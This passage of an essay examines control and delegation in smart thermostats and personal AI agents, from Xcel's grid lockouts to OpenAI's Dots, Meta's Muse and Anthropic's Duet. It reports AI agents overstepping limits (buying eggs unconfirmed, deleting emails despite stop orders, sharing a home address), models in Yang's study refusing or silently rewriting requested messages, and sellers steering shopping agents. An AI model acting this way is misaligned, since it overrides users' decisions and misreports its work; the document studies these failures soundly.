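Xcel had disclosed the possibility, though not prominently. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan utilities say their customers will control their own thermostats* quotes two statements from the company's website. In the first, Xcel told customers that they could opt out "at any time"; in the second, it warned of rare emergencies in which they could not override an event, so anyone who read only the first would have been misled.

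Xcel Energy's *AC Rewards Program Terms for Minnesota Residential Customers* are clearer. They separate voluntary events from mandatory ones, which Xcel may call only after an official alert that the grid can no longer meet expected demand. Xcel promises to notify customers of mandatory events by email. It may also remove customers who opt out of voluntary events too often.

A limit on overrides during a grid emergency is defensible if people understand it when they sign up and anyone endangered by the heat can still override the system. A power cut would have been worse for most people than the Colorado lockout, and it would also have affected neighbours who had never received a rebate. If everyone could leave during an emergency, the programme would be least reliable when it was most needed. None of the published accounts of the Colorado event mentions an exemption for medical need.

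Better explanations might have won more consent. In Xcel's focus groups, some customers were more willing to put up with discomfort if it would help avoid a blackout. Yet one web page for Xcel Energy's programme still promises "complete control" and the right to leave any event at any time. On a page for Xcel customers in Colorado and Minnesota, Google tells Nest owners that they "will always remain in control". Both promises are true on almost every day of the year, but not on the day when people are most likely to want to override.

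### Who counts as the user at home

Denver7 describes the house in Arvada as belonging to Talarico's partner, while Talarico called it "our house". Only one of them needed to accept the terms for the lockout to apply to both. Xcel's Minnesota contract goes further and requires the customer to make reasonable attempts to "restrict access by others" to the thermostat. Read literally, "others" includes the customer's spouse, children and guests.

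The person who signs up is often a man. Men made up 69% of the participants who answered Xcel's end-of-season survey, though the typical household had about three people. The owners in Yang and Newman's Nest study were nearly all men too. In *Who's In Control?*, a 2019 study of 18 people in shared smart homes, Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner found that whoever installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them, and that parents and children negotiated over their use. Most of the participants had brought the devices home themselves, so the study probably understates other household members' complaints.

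A system that learns from corrections can widen this gap without anyone intending it. For example, a thermostat might set the evening temperature to the average of recent adjustments. One partner likes 68°F and the other 72°F, but the first makes eight of every ten adjustments because the app is on his phone. The result is 0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 72 = 68.8°F. Weighting the partners equally would give 70°F. A child who isn't allowed to adjust the thermostat has no influence on the average.

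The partner who likes 72°F could correct the thermostat more often, but then the temperature would depend on which of them was willing to keep adjusting it longer. The Colorado professor avoided this with his handwritten Nest schedule. His family could still turn the dial, but the schedule would return the thermostat to his settings.

A system may fail to detect guests, as PreHeat did with the visitor who had no radio tag, or treat their preferences as the household's, as the Nest did with the visiting daughter.

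Researchers who rely on thermostat data often cannot see these conflicts either. Brandon and colleagues note in their draft that they could not tell who in a household used the app, or how many people did. Some of the 1.7 overrides a day could have been one person undoing another's setting, and the researchers could not have distinguished this from one person changing their mind.

### What sways a shopping agent

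When a thermostat serves someone else's goal, people can at least feel the result. A shopper who asks an AI agent for a kettle sees only the one it picked and perhaps two alternatives, so they can't easily tell whether it left out a better one.

Sellers and page layouts can influence that choice. In 2025 experiments for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues had AI agents shop in a mock online store. They randomly varied the products' positions on the page, prices, ratings and labels. Position had a strong effect, though different models favoured different places. A "sponsored" label made the agents less likely to choose a product, while an endorsement from the platform made them more likely to. A product could gain a substantial share of sales when a seller's AI made small changes to its description to suit the buying agents.

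In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation by Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft, agents acting for customers dealt with agents acting for businesses. The customers' agents were severely biased towards the first proposal they received, so responding quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as making a better offer.

These results demonstrate steering because the shopper's request stayed the same while something irrelevant to it changed the purchase. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the effects may now be much larger or smaller. The steering came from sellers or the layout of the market, and neither experiment tested whether the company that provides an agent biases the agent's choices for money.

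Providers can have financial reasons to favour some options over others. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, merchants paid it a fee on each completed sale. The company said that the fee did not influence product results, but that its ranking of merchants selling the same item considered whether they offered in-chat checkout, along with price, quality and availability. This could favour merchants who pay the fee, though it could also just make buying easier for the user. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT and promised that adverts would not influence the answers.

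An incentive to steer users does not show that a provider is steering them. A provider could test for steering by randomly varying which merchants pay a fee, keeping the products and requests the same, and checking whether the recommendations change. Outsiders can compare an agent's choices with the best available offers, but they rarely know which merchants paid or how much, and an agent can choose badly for reasons unrelated to fees.

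How the provider is paid also matters. A subscription gives it a reason to keep customers satisfied enough to renew, and advertising gives it a reason to keep people looking. A commission pays only when somebody buys something. The best recommendation for the person whose old kettle still works is to buy nothing, which earns no commission. Even if no one sets a value for w, an agent trained partly on completed purchases would learn to favour purchases.

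## When acting for a person overrides their agency

An assistant that earns no commission can still take a decision away from its user, and people don't always mind. Barkhuus and Dey devised their three levels of interactivity for a 2003 experiment comparing mobile phone services. With personalisation, people set the rules themselves, while a passive service only informs them and an active one acts for them. They studied how much control people felt they had at each level and which level they preferred.

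Barkhuus and Dey found that participants felt less in control with passive or active services than when they set the rules themselves. Participants still preferred those services, which Barkhuus and Dey had not expected. Nova quotes their conclusion that people will accept "a large degree of autonomy" from an application if it is useful enough to make up for the lost control.

A passive service never acts, so its users made every decision about the phone, just as people who set their own rules did. Oddly, they still felt less in control. The sensing alone may have been enough to cause this. *The Context Gap*, Barkhuus's summary of her doctoral dissertation, describes what is evidently the same experiment and reports that it also affected people's sense of location privacy.

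She calls the equipment "pre-prototype technology", so participants were reacting to an early version of an idea, without months of experience using it. Barkhuus and Dey suspected that people who liked an active service at first might grow frustrated and turn it off, but a study of first impressions can't test that. Barkhuus advised letting users define the actions an application takes, which is close to the level her participants had liked least.

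### Feeling in control and being in control

Felt control can differ from actual control, which is what a person can bring about or prevent. A hotel guest who adjusts a disconnected thermostat feels in control of the temperature but can't change it. Willingness to delegate is different from both. Someone who leaves her tax return to an accountant may have little idea what he writes on it and no wish to know, but she can replace him next year.

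In *User Control in Ubiquitous Computing*, Spiekermann uses the psychologist James Averill's finer division of control. Cognitive control means understanding what is happening, behavioural control means being able to act on it, and decisional control means having options to choose from. During the Colorado lockout, Xcel's customers could tell that their homes were hot but could not change the setting. The Nest owners who had misunderstood their own schedules could change the setting but lacked cognitive control, so another button would not have helped them.

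People don't always want the option that formally gives them more control. Spiekermann's team tested ways to stop strangers from reading the radio tags that retailers hoped to put in everyday goods. One scheme locked each tag as the customer left the shop and let them decide when to unlock it. Of more than 500 participants, over 60% preferred to disable the tags permanently at the exit, although this ruled out later services that relied on them. Spiekermann attributes this preference to the trouble people had with complicated privacy tools.

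How much people will delegate also depends on what they are used to. When Spiekermann wrote in about 2007, American drivers had largely accepted automatic gearboxes that many Europeans still resisted. She adds that people at work tend to adjust to however much control their employer gives them. If so, being content with very little control is weak evidence that someone would have chosen it.

### How delegation can support agency

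In *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, Brey (2006) describes autonomy as self-governance. Self-governance includes choosing which decisions not to make. A woman who buys a thermostat so that she never has to think about her heating again has decided how to spend her time. A designer who insisted on asking her about it anyway, for the sake of her autonomy, would be ignoring her choice.

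Tennenhouse's argument for proactive computing, as Brey presents it, is that it saves people's attention. In a home with hundreds of networked devices, people who had to approve every step would become little more than input and output devices for their machines. If 200 devices each asked one question a week, a person would get about 29 questions a day, or nearly two every waking hour, mostly about things like filters and batteries. Delegating them all would leave her more attention for decisions she cares about.

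Some people can't carry out certain choices themselves without automation. Brey mentions that smart surroundings may give disabled and older people more control over their homes. A man who can barely move his arms may have to wait for a carer to open the blinds, so a motor that opens them at eight doesn't replace anything he would have done himself. But a voice-controlled motor would also open them, and it would let him choose when. This is a stronger argument for automation than for anticipation, which would help him further mainly if he found it hard to give the command, as people with severe fatigue or memory loss can.

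Dependence on a tool need not be a loss either. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, recall King Thamus in Plato's *Phaedrus*, who feared that writing would make people rely on reminders instead of memory. He may have been right about memory, but hardly anyone now regards literacy as a threat. Schiller and colleagues also argue that people's interests take shape through their relationships, surroundings and tools. On that view, an assistant's influence on someone doesn't by itself show that she has lost agency, because the people and things around her have influenced her too.

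Schiller and colleagues worry about the user's initiative. Suppose someone asks an assistant when to leave for her next meeting, and it looks up the calendar entry, the address and the route. She saves several steps and avoids the distractions of her inbox, but she no longer takes part in putting that information together. An assistant that anticipates the question goes further, because it acts before she has formed an intention. They call this intercepting her initiative.

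### Technology paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas coined the term "technology paternalism" for paternalism by machines. Their definition, quoted in Nova (2008), *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions*, adds that the machine acts on its own and that its coded rules can become "absolute", so that nobody can overrule them. One of their examples is a car that beeps when the driver hasn't fastened the seat belt. A passenger might nag just as persistently, but the driver could explain that he is only moving the car out of the garage.

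Spiekermann and Pallas say engineers, marketers and regulators are likely to write those rules. At work, an employer is often involved as well. Kinder, Ball and Busby (2007), in *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces*, applied the concept to road maintenance and construction in the UK. Brey expects a system at work to serve the organisation that owns it before the employee who uses it. He also imagines a car that won't let its driver out in a no-parking zone. The driver can still decide to get out but can't act on that decision. Delft Design for Values' *Design for Human Autonomy* (2025) similarly separates the capability to make intentional decisions from freedom, which it treats as a political matter.

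Spiekermann and Pallas thought that control was hard to reconcile with Weiser's idea of computers that go unnoticed, because people can control only what they attend to. Tennenhouse wanted to spare people that attention. Spiekermann and Pallas proposed a general right to overrule a machine's decisions, with exceptions made only after careful thought. Nova illustrates the need for this right with a system that calls the emergency services because a grandmother hasn't opened her fridge for two weeks, when she is away visiting her grandson.

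In *Ambient Intelligence and Problems with Inferring Desires from Behaviour*, Søraker and Brey (2007) doubt that letting people override a device is enough. Many people can't or won't reconfigure it, so they will probably go along with whatever it requires.

People may also adapt to a system before it overrides them. A system that infers desires from behaviour works best when the behaviour is clear and predictable, and Søraker and Brey expect its users to learn to act that way, much as pet owners learn to give distinct commands. If restless rolling in bed made a machine brew coffee, someone who wanted another hour's sleep might learn to lie still, so the machine would not act against their wishes.

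In an earlier paper, Brey lists what a system would have to do to leave people in control: be right about their wishes nearly all the time, let them correct it easily, and keep third parties from influencing it. He doubts that real products would manage this. He also worries about systems that guess correctly. If a device calculates, in a way nobody can follow, that its owner wants 200 bottles of Chardonnay, she has to distrust either the device or herself. Brey thinks the device becomes "in a way, our master" if she learns to defer to it.

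The claim seems too strong when applied to a hall light, or to a friend whose book recommendations someone has followed for years. It is more convincing when the person can't check the reasoning, has nobody else to ask and would find it hard to stop.

### Six questions to ask about an action

Horvitz's threshold helps a designer judge whether acting is likely to be worthwhile, but it doesn't settle whose decision it was. Six questions can help the designer judge that.

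1. Did the person authorise this kind of action? Buying a heating controller authorises it to heat the house, and not to tell an insurer when the house is empty. Schiller and colleagues cite a proposal that an assistant should stay within its user's expectations and ask permission before it behaves in a new way.
2. Would they endorse it if told? This covers things nobody thought to authorise, such as closing a window in a sudden storm. Until somebody does tell them, the answer is a guess.
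3. Can they notice it in time to respond?
4. Can they undo it at low cost? Effort and embarrassment count as costs, along with money.
5. Who bears the error? The user's permission covers risks to the user, but a neighbour or colleague may not have agreed to anything.
6. Does it narrow later options? An action can do this directly, by spending money or closing off an offer, or gradually, by leaving the person less able to choose.

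Adding up the answers would be a mistake because some depend on each other. The share of unwanted actions that people correct is roughly the share they notice in time multiplied by the share of those they bother to undo. If a woman notices 40% of her assistant's unwanted actions in time and undoes 75% of those, she corrects 30% of the total, even if the product always offers an override.

### A light, a stove, a meeting and a purchase

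A hall light might come on when a woman gets up at night. A sensor might cut the power to the stove while a man with dementia is cooking. An assistant with access to another woman's calendar might decline a meeting for her and later buy her a new water filter.

| | Light switched on | Stove shut off | Meeting declined | Filter bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised? | Yes, by the person who installed it | Perhaps, a year ago | Unclear | Yes, within a limit |
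| Endorsed if told? | Almost always | Varies from day to day | Usually | Depends how much she hears |
| Noticeable in time? | Yes | He notices the cold pan, perhaps not the cause | Not without a message | When the bill or parcel arrives |
| Cheap to undo? | Yes | Yes, but that may defeat the purpose | For a short time | A return takes effort |
| Who bears the error? | Her and anyone asleep nearby | Him and his neighbours | Her and the organiser | Mostly her |
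| Narrows later options? | Hardly | It could do so or prevent it | Possibly | Slightly, unless it starts a subscription |

The light passes nearly every test for the woman who installed it. But it also wakes her partner, who sleeps with the bedroom door open and did not agree to it. His lack of consent matters little because either of them can switch the light off. It would matter more if only her phone could change the setting.

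The answers conflict most over the stove. Suppose the man agreed to the automatic shut-off a year ago, when he understood it, but is furious when it cuts the power this evening while he is stirring soup. His earlier permission supports the shut-off, but his present objection counts against it. Asking whether he would endorse it "if told" doesn't help much if he can't follow the explanation. An easy way to undo the shut-off is also less attractive than usual, because someone who has forgotten a pan once may restart the stove and forget it again. Either choice could limit his later options. He may give up cooking if the stove keeps shutting off, but a kitchen fire could destroy his home.

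The best argument for cutting power to the resident's stove over his objection is that a fire would endanger the people upstairs, who never agreed to that risk. This justifies only what is needed to prevent the fire, which doesn't include keeping the stove off for the rest of the evening or reporting every burnt pan to his son.

Declining a meeting takes more away in one respect than stopping the man at the stove, though it seems trivial by comparison, because he at least knows that something has stopped him. Suppose the assistant declines 20 invitations a month and is right about 19 of them, but the other was a chance to join a project the woman would have loved. She never finds out, because her calendar just shows a free hour. The error also affects the organiser, who may conclude that she isn't interested and stop inviting her.

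Whether she authorised this depends on what she meant by letting the assistant manage her calendar. She may have meant moving appointments, not answering other people in her name. Saving her attention is a poor reason for not telling her, because reading the 20 refusals at ten seconds each would take just over three minutes a month, though she would need to see the list before the meetings took place.

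The purchase is the most clearly authorised, if she has told the assistant to replace household supplies that cost less than $30. But whether she endorses it could depend on how much she knows about it. She might be pleased that a filter has arrived, but less pleased to learn that the assistant chose this one because the seller paid a fee. So the second question has to cover the reasons for an action as well as its result. A mistake would also hurt her more than the seller. If the filter doesn't fit, she has to spend half an hour returning it or lose her money, and the seller keeps the sale if she doesn't return it.

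Brey describes a more extreme case, in which the consultancy Accenture proposed a Barbie doll that checks its wardrobe and orders more clothes with the child's pocket money, possibly without its owner knowing. A parent could probably get a refund for a tennis outfit, but the proposal is flawed in nearly every other respect.

Spiekermann cites experiments from the early 2000s in which shoppers often rejected a software agent's choice and decided only after a long search of their own. This was inefficient, but it protected them from bad choices. That protection may be weaker now, given how many wrong answers people accepted in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

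### The satisfied user

Suppose the woman with the calendar assistant does read the list of refusals every month for two years, approves all of them and says she is delighted. She authorised the refusals and could reverse them. But she may have stopped thinking about which meetings matter to her. If she has, her approval is no longer a separate check on the assistant's choices.

In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe situations in which "decisions migrate to the system", or in which the system shapes decisions without the person realising. They study chatbots that talk like caring companions, and they locate the harm in the pattern of a long relationship, where each exchange may look harmless. The same could be true of an assistant's sensible refusals over two years, so a test that examines one action at a time could miss the problem.

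*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani et al., 2026) lists "autonomy erosion" among the main risks of robots that adapt to individual people. The paper stresses that it matters who starts a change. A user who picks a robot's voice or sets how often it sends notifications knows what has changed, but she may find it harder to notice changes the robot makes based on her behaviour. Keeping users involved in the robot's learning could help, though the paper considers it unclear whether they would stay engaged over time.

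Andriella and colleagues drew on earlier research and on debates among sixteen experts, while Xu and colleagues built on philosophical work about vulnerability. Both papers give good reasons to worry, but arguments of this kind can't establish how often satisfied users lose the ability to choose.

It also matters which ability a person might lose. The woman has probably become slower at sorting invitations, but that seems less important than whether she could tell if the assistant were doing badly, and could take the job back or give it to someone else. One way to test her judgement would be to have her sort a month's invitations before she sees what the assistant did. If she disagrees with some of its choices and can say why, her judgement is intact. If she has no opinion about any of them, her satisfaction is little evidence that the refusals serve her, although she may not care much about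 meetings, which is a good reason to delegate them.

The worry about satisfied users can easily be taken too far. If we treat complaints as evidence of harm and contentment as evidence of harm too deep for the user to notice, nothing she says could count in the assistant's favour. We could use the same reasoning to dismiss the wishes of the man who likes his automatic blinds, or of one of the residents who turned down QuietCare, since their wishes have causes too.

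Xu and colleagues object to rules that single out groups such as older people as vulnerable, because the label "justifies overriding the user's own account of what she needs". They use the term "pathogenic vulnerability" for cases where an attempt to protect people leaves them worse off. An example might be a house that made an exhausted man choose his own lighting every evening to keep him in practice.

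They propose instead that a system respond to a person's current situation and drop its assessment once the situation has passed. This is better than a permanent label, but the system would still have to infer what the person needs. One of the signs they list for a threat to autonomy is that someone is delegating consequential choices. A system that acted on that sign would be inferring from a woman's behaviour that she needs to decide more for herself, and that inference could be as wrong as the Nest's was about the visiting daughter.

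It seems reasonable to treat a person's satisfaction with an assistant as evidence, though other evidence can outweigh it. Anyone who wants to override her stated wish to keep the assistant should have evidence beyond the wish itself, such as a false belief she holds about what the assistant does, or refusals it never showed her. Even then, they should first tell her, or suggest that she try two weeks without it. If she tries that and still wants the assistant back, she should have it.

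This works less well for the man at the stove, who may not remember the fortnight. Someone else will sometimes have to judge for him, but they can at least limit that judgement to the stove this evening, without concluding that his wishes no longer count in general.

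## How personal AI agents take initiative and ask permission

The assistant that declined meetings was a made-up example, but by December 2026 ChatGPT subscribers could set up something much like it. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, on 29 September, about two weeks after Meta released a rival, Muse. Anthropic followed with Claude Duet in October. Hardly anyone has used one of these products for as long as three months.

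### What the agents watch and when they act

Muse and Dots can both access their users' email, calendars and logins, according to Parvez's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026). Keverenge reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026) that each Dot also runs on a separate computer in the cloud, where it can browse the web, and that plugins let it work with over 4,000 apps.

A dot can start work because its user gave it a goal, such as monitoring an internet bill. It also reviews connected apps and runs scheduled checks between conversations, according to Southern's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (2026). In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the dot orders it only after the user approves the details. The dot is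 similar to the dinner-ordering assistant imagined earlier, except that the dot asks every time.

OpenAI gives a more ambitious example in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. A dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, reads the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user may never have thought to check the price again.

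Duet, the assistant in Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, sends a briefing every morning, drafts next steps and then doesn't contact the user again until something needs their attention. The example uses a fictional owner of a chain of cafés. Her briefing lists a permit for a new branch, which needs her approval and a $640 fee, and the refunds Duet has drafted for 27 wrong deliveries.

M.G. Siegler, an investor and blogger who has tried Muse and Dots, writes in *Profoundly Proactive* (2026) that such services monitor a person's inbox, calendar and to-do list to decide what to nudge them about. He gets useful reminders every day, such as one to answer a message by the deadline it mentions. He wants the agents to start conversations partly because he thinks "most people still have absolutely no idea what to do with them".

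A dot starts with ChatGPT's existing memory of its user, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, and Duet uses the memory from the Claude app. People can read a summary of ChatGPT's memory, but OpenAI cautions that the summary may omit details the system can use.

Dots previously required a more expensive plan, but became available to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that a limited launch would help the company and its users learn how people use the agents. Duet is still a research preview for paying subscribers in the United States, with a waiting list. Muse is the most popular of the three for which figures exist. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people had used it, though that figure doesn't measure how much they let it do.

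### Which actions need approval

When one of OpenAI's Dots agents starts research that nobody requested, it has read-only tools, so it can't send messages, change anything in a connected app or control a browser. Any action that follows goes through a separate check, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). The agent needs the user's approval to buy anything, and it leaves password changes to the user. Users can also write "Custom Rules" that block particular actions or make the agent ask first.

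Users can let a dot take many actions by itself that fall between read-only research and purchases, such as moving a meeting or answering an email. Elon Musk's company xAI offers a similar agent. According to its documentation, *Use Grok Bot*, software reviews each action beforehand and "most actions run on their own". For the rest, the user sees a card with options to allow the action once, always allow it or deny it. xAI advises users to set explicit limits on sending messages, spending money, deleting data and accepting legal terms.

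An approval can cover more than the user has in mind. Since 2 December, ChatGPT dots have been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords if the user agrees. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). Someone who approves a login to check one order may not realise that the dot can still get into the account a week later.

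In Anthropic's café example, Duet also takes an action that the owner hasn't separately approved. After she agrees to pay the $640 permit fee, Duet reports that it has paid and has asked the county for an inspection on 6 or 7 November. Many owners would be glad to have this routine request handled for them, but she learns about it only after the county has received it. Later, Duet asks her before emailing an investor. The example is advertising, so it can't show how Duet behaves in practice, but it suggests what Anthropic expects its customers to find acceptable.

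Requests for approval can also expire. The café owner has eight minutes to approve the payment, and xAI gives people about ten minutes to approve actions in work that the agent started without them. If the action doesn't happen once the time runs out, silence counts as refusal, whereas in Mozer's house and the house with the countdown it counted as permission.

A user can watch what a dot is doing, redirect it, or pause it at any time. Pausing prevents the next action but does not recall an email the dot has already sent. xAI likewise warns that an approval "does not reverse work already completed".

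### One delayed flight

Suppose a woman has connected an agent to her email and calendar. She is due to fly from Chicago to Boston at three in the afternoon and have dinner with a client at eight. At noon the airline emails her that the flight will leave three hours late. The table shows what an agent would do if it worked roughly as these companies describe.

| What the agent does | What she can decide | If she does nothing |
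|---|---|---|
| Reads the airline's email | Nothing now, since she connected her inbox months ago | It reads the email |
| Infers that she still wants to get to the dinner | Nothing, unless it asks | It works from that guess |
| Looks up other flights | Nothing, unless she has a rule against it | The search goes ahead |
| Offers her two flights | Take one, ask for others or decline | She keeps the delayed flight |
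| Signs in to the airline's website | Approve or refuse | She keeps the delayed flight |
| Changes the booking for $90 | Approve or refuse the payment | The request expires |
| Emails the client and her husband | Approve, edit or refuse, unless she has always allowed such emails | It depends on her earlier permission |
| Remembers that she paid to arrive on time | Delete the memory, if she finds it | It may influence the next offer |

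The agent makes its most important inference before it gives her the clearest choices. It knows about the delay, but it is guessing that she wants to get to Boston in time. She might be relieved to have an excuse to skip the dinner, or prefer to talk to the client by video. An agent that starts by offering two flights leaves out those possibilities, though she can still raise them herself. She also sees only the flights it selected, which might not be the best ones for her, for reasons given in the previous sections.

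The first step is less secure than it looks, because a criminal could have written the email. xAI's agent does not treat text from an email or web page as a request from its user. OpenAI has protections against hidden instructions on web pages but acknowledges that these protections only reduce the risk.

If she is in a meeting from noon until one, a permission request that expires after ten minutes is useless to her, and the cheap seat may be gone when she comes out. She could avoid this next time by letting the agent rebook flights and notify people without asking. That would be sensible for flight delays, but the permission would also apply on a day when she wanted to miss the dinner.

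### Why an agent is harder to limit than a thermostat

PreHeat only had to decide whether to heat a house, so its designers could work out the consequences of either choice. Designers can't do this for every action of an agent connected to thousands of apps. If each of 4,000 apps allowed ten actions, the agent would have 40,000 to choose from. The companies that build these agents therefore write rules for broad types of action, such as purchases, and these rules can miss what matters in a particular case.

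TechSpot reported that Muse, without its user's permission, gave the user's home address to another person on Facebook Marketplace, where people sell second-hand goods, and invited them over. If someone has asked an agent to arrange a sale, messaging a buyer is an ordinary part of the task. The harm in this case came from including the address and the invitation in the message.

The incident also involved a stranger who might have travelled to the house in good faith. A thermostat affects people in the same building, who can usually complain to whoever set it, but personal agents regularly affect people elsewhere who may not know that they are dealing with software or who is behind it. In an internal experiment, Meta had human contractors handle some of Muse's calls, and one contractor made a racist remark on a call. Meta ended the experiment after employees raised privacy concerns.

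Some of an agent's mistakes are easier to undo than others. If it makes a house too warm, someone can turn down the thermostat, but if it gives a stranger an address, it can't take that back. Other mistakes can be only partly undone. The traveller to Boston could change her booking again, though it might cost another $90 and her original seat might be gone. If the agent mistakenly told the client that dinner was off, a second email would correct the error, but the dinner might still not happen.

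Approval rules have also failed outright. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for $31, including delivery and other charges, without asking him to confirm. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before making purchases, and said its safeguards had fallen short.

A year later, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, let an open-source agent called OpenClaw go through her inbox. She had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. According to her account, reported by TechCrunch, the agent began deleting emails and kept going despite messages she sent from her phone telling it to stop, until she ran to the computer it was running on. She thought the size of the inbox had made the agent condense its record of the conversation to save space, losing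 her instruction to wait.

Yue's case is worrying because she did what a careful user should do. She stated the limit in advance, tried the agent on a smaller inbox first, and was watching when it went wrong. But we can't tell from a handful of reports how often personal agents go too far. People are more likely to tell a journalist about a deleted inbox than about an unwanted calendar entry, and they can't report an action they never discover.

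### What happens to approval with experience

The best figures on how delegation changes over time come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default before it changes a file or runs a command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it run with automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

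Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to people no longer approving every step and instead watching for trouble. This makes sense, since someone who has approved each step has less reason to interrupt. However, the comparison is weakened because people who disliked the agent may have quit long before their 750th session.

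This kind of supervision seems unlikely to carry over to personal agents. A programmer often has the agent's work on screen, can test it, and can usually restore an earlier version. A dot, however, may work while its user is asleep. If dot users switch off approvals as the programmers did, many will not be there to interrupt. Siegler writes that many early adopters already have their agents do certain tasks automatically, but he gives no figures.

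Anthropic has also reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. It cited "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, as a reason for letting software make some of these decisions. This rate does not prove that people approve without reading, since most of the requests were probably fine. But that habit could form because somebody who approved everything unread would make the same choice as the average user about 13 times in 14 and would rarely have reason to regret it.

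Research on phones provides stronger evidence that repetition is to blame. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues had people install apps over three weeks and showed them warnings about the permissions each app requested. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. Participants had to spot risky permissions in a standard list. Judging whether an email to a client has the right tone takes more thought, so people might read it more carefully, or they might give up sooner.

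### When earlier conversations prevail over a current request

Approval prompts are built on the assumption that the agent is offering what the user asked for. Wei Yang's *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) tested what happens when a user changes their mind after an assistant has learned about them through a long conversation.

In one experiment, six AI models each talked for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. In some conversations the executive stood by the decision, in some he wavered, and in others he came to regret it. He then asked, without explaining why, for a message that went against the conversation. For example, after defending the removal, he asked for an email offering Alex the job back.

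In 45 runs per model, GPT-5.5 always wrote the message, Gemini 3.1-Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote it 44 times each, GLM-5 34 times, Kimi K2.6 26 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only four times. Claude usually withheld the message and asked the executive to explain or reconsider. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests with no conversation beforehand, they wrote all 130 messages, so the requests alone did not lead them to withhold a message.

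The models made changes nobody had requested in 71 of the 197 messages they wrote. DeepSeek did so in 29 of its 44, mostly by adding apologies or other conciliatory language.

The changes were more serious in a second scenario, in which a company founder spent ten rounds preparing to sell shares to the public, then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only nine of 90 responses provided that email. In 45 responses the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one saying that the share sale was on hold or delayed. GPT-5.4, which replaced GPT-5.5 in this scenario, described the sale as on hold or delayed in 13 of its 15 responses.

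Some hesitation is reasonable, since a human assistant who had spent an hour helping to plan a share sale would probably also ask what had changed. A model could have respected the founder's decision by asking and then writing the email, instead of quietly writing a different one. Yang did not test how the models respond to a user who gives a reason.

Yang then tested how 360 American adults reacted to an assistant whose lines were all scripted. Participants imagined that they had invested $10,000 in a start-up and worked with the assistant on a letter recommending it to others. Later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. Every participant chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement giving a reason and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. The assistant then gave a randomly assigned response.

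| The assistant's response | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Openly resisted, citing their earlier work | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Questioned the decision without citing that work | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Questioned the decision, citing their own top reason for investing | 47% | 0% | 53% |
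| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing this out | 12% | 75% | 13% |

Participants saw the full letter and had to approve it before it went out. They could also ask for changes or hold it back. Despite this approval prompt, 45 of the 60 people who received the wrong letter sent it. They were no more likely than people who got the right letter to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their mind.

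Of the 45, 34 said afterwards that they now wanted to suspend the investment and 11 said they still wanted to cancel, so we can't conclude that all of them were tricked. The assistant's letter may have persuaded some of the 34, but people also changed their minds without it. When the assistant wrote the cancellation as asked, 26 of 60 people later said they preferred to suspend. Only seven of the 60 sent nothing, so at least 19 must have sent a cancellation and then said they would rather suspend. Participants were evidently not very attached to a decision about imaginary money. The experiment still shows that most people will approve a letter that contradicts an instruction they gave a few minutes earlier.

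The experiment also complicates the rule for choosing whether to act, ask or wait, because asking can change what people do. Merely offering an opinion first cut the share of people who sent the letter from 88% to 61%. Some people may have been glad of the chance to reconsider, but such a question is not a neutral way to find out what they want.

The models in Yang's study could read the earlier conversation. The study did not test memory that lasts across months of separate conversations, which Dots and Duet use, or the newer models behind those products. The effect could be weaker when an agent has a few remembered facts instead of a long conversation, or stronger after a year in which the agent has usually been right.

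An assistant can also keep following an instruction after the user's needs have changed. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (2026), Sam Illingworth describes telling his research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in his field later began to appear in other forms. The tool left it out for months, and he noticed only because colleagues kept emailing him papers that it should have found. Unlike the founder, Illingworth had authorised what the software did, but it never showed him what it had rejected, so he didn't know to withdraw the instruction.

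### What developers' own rules require

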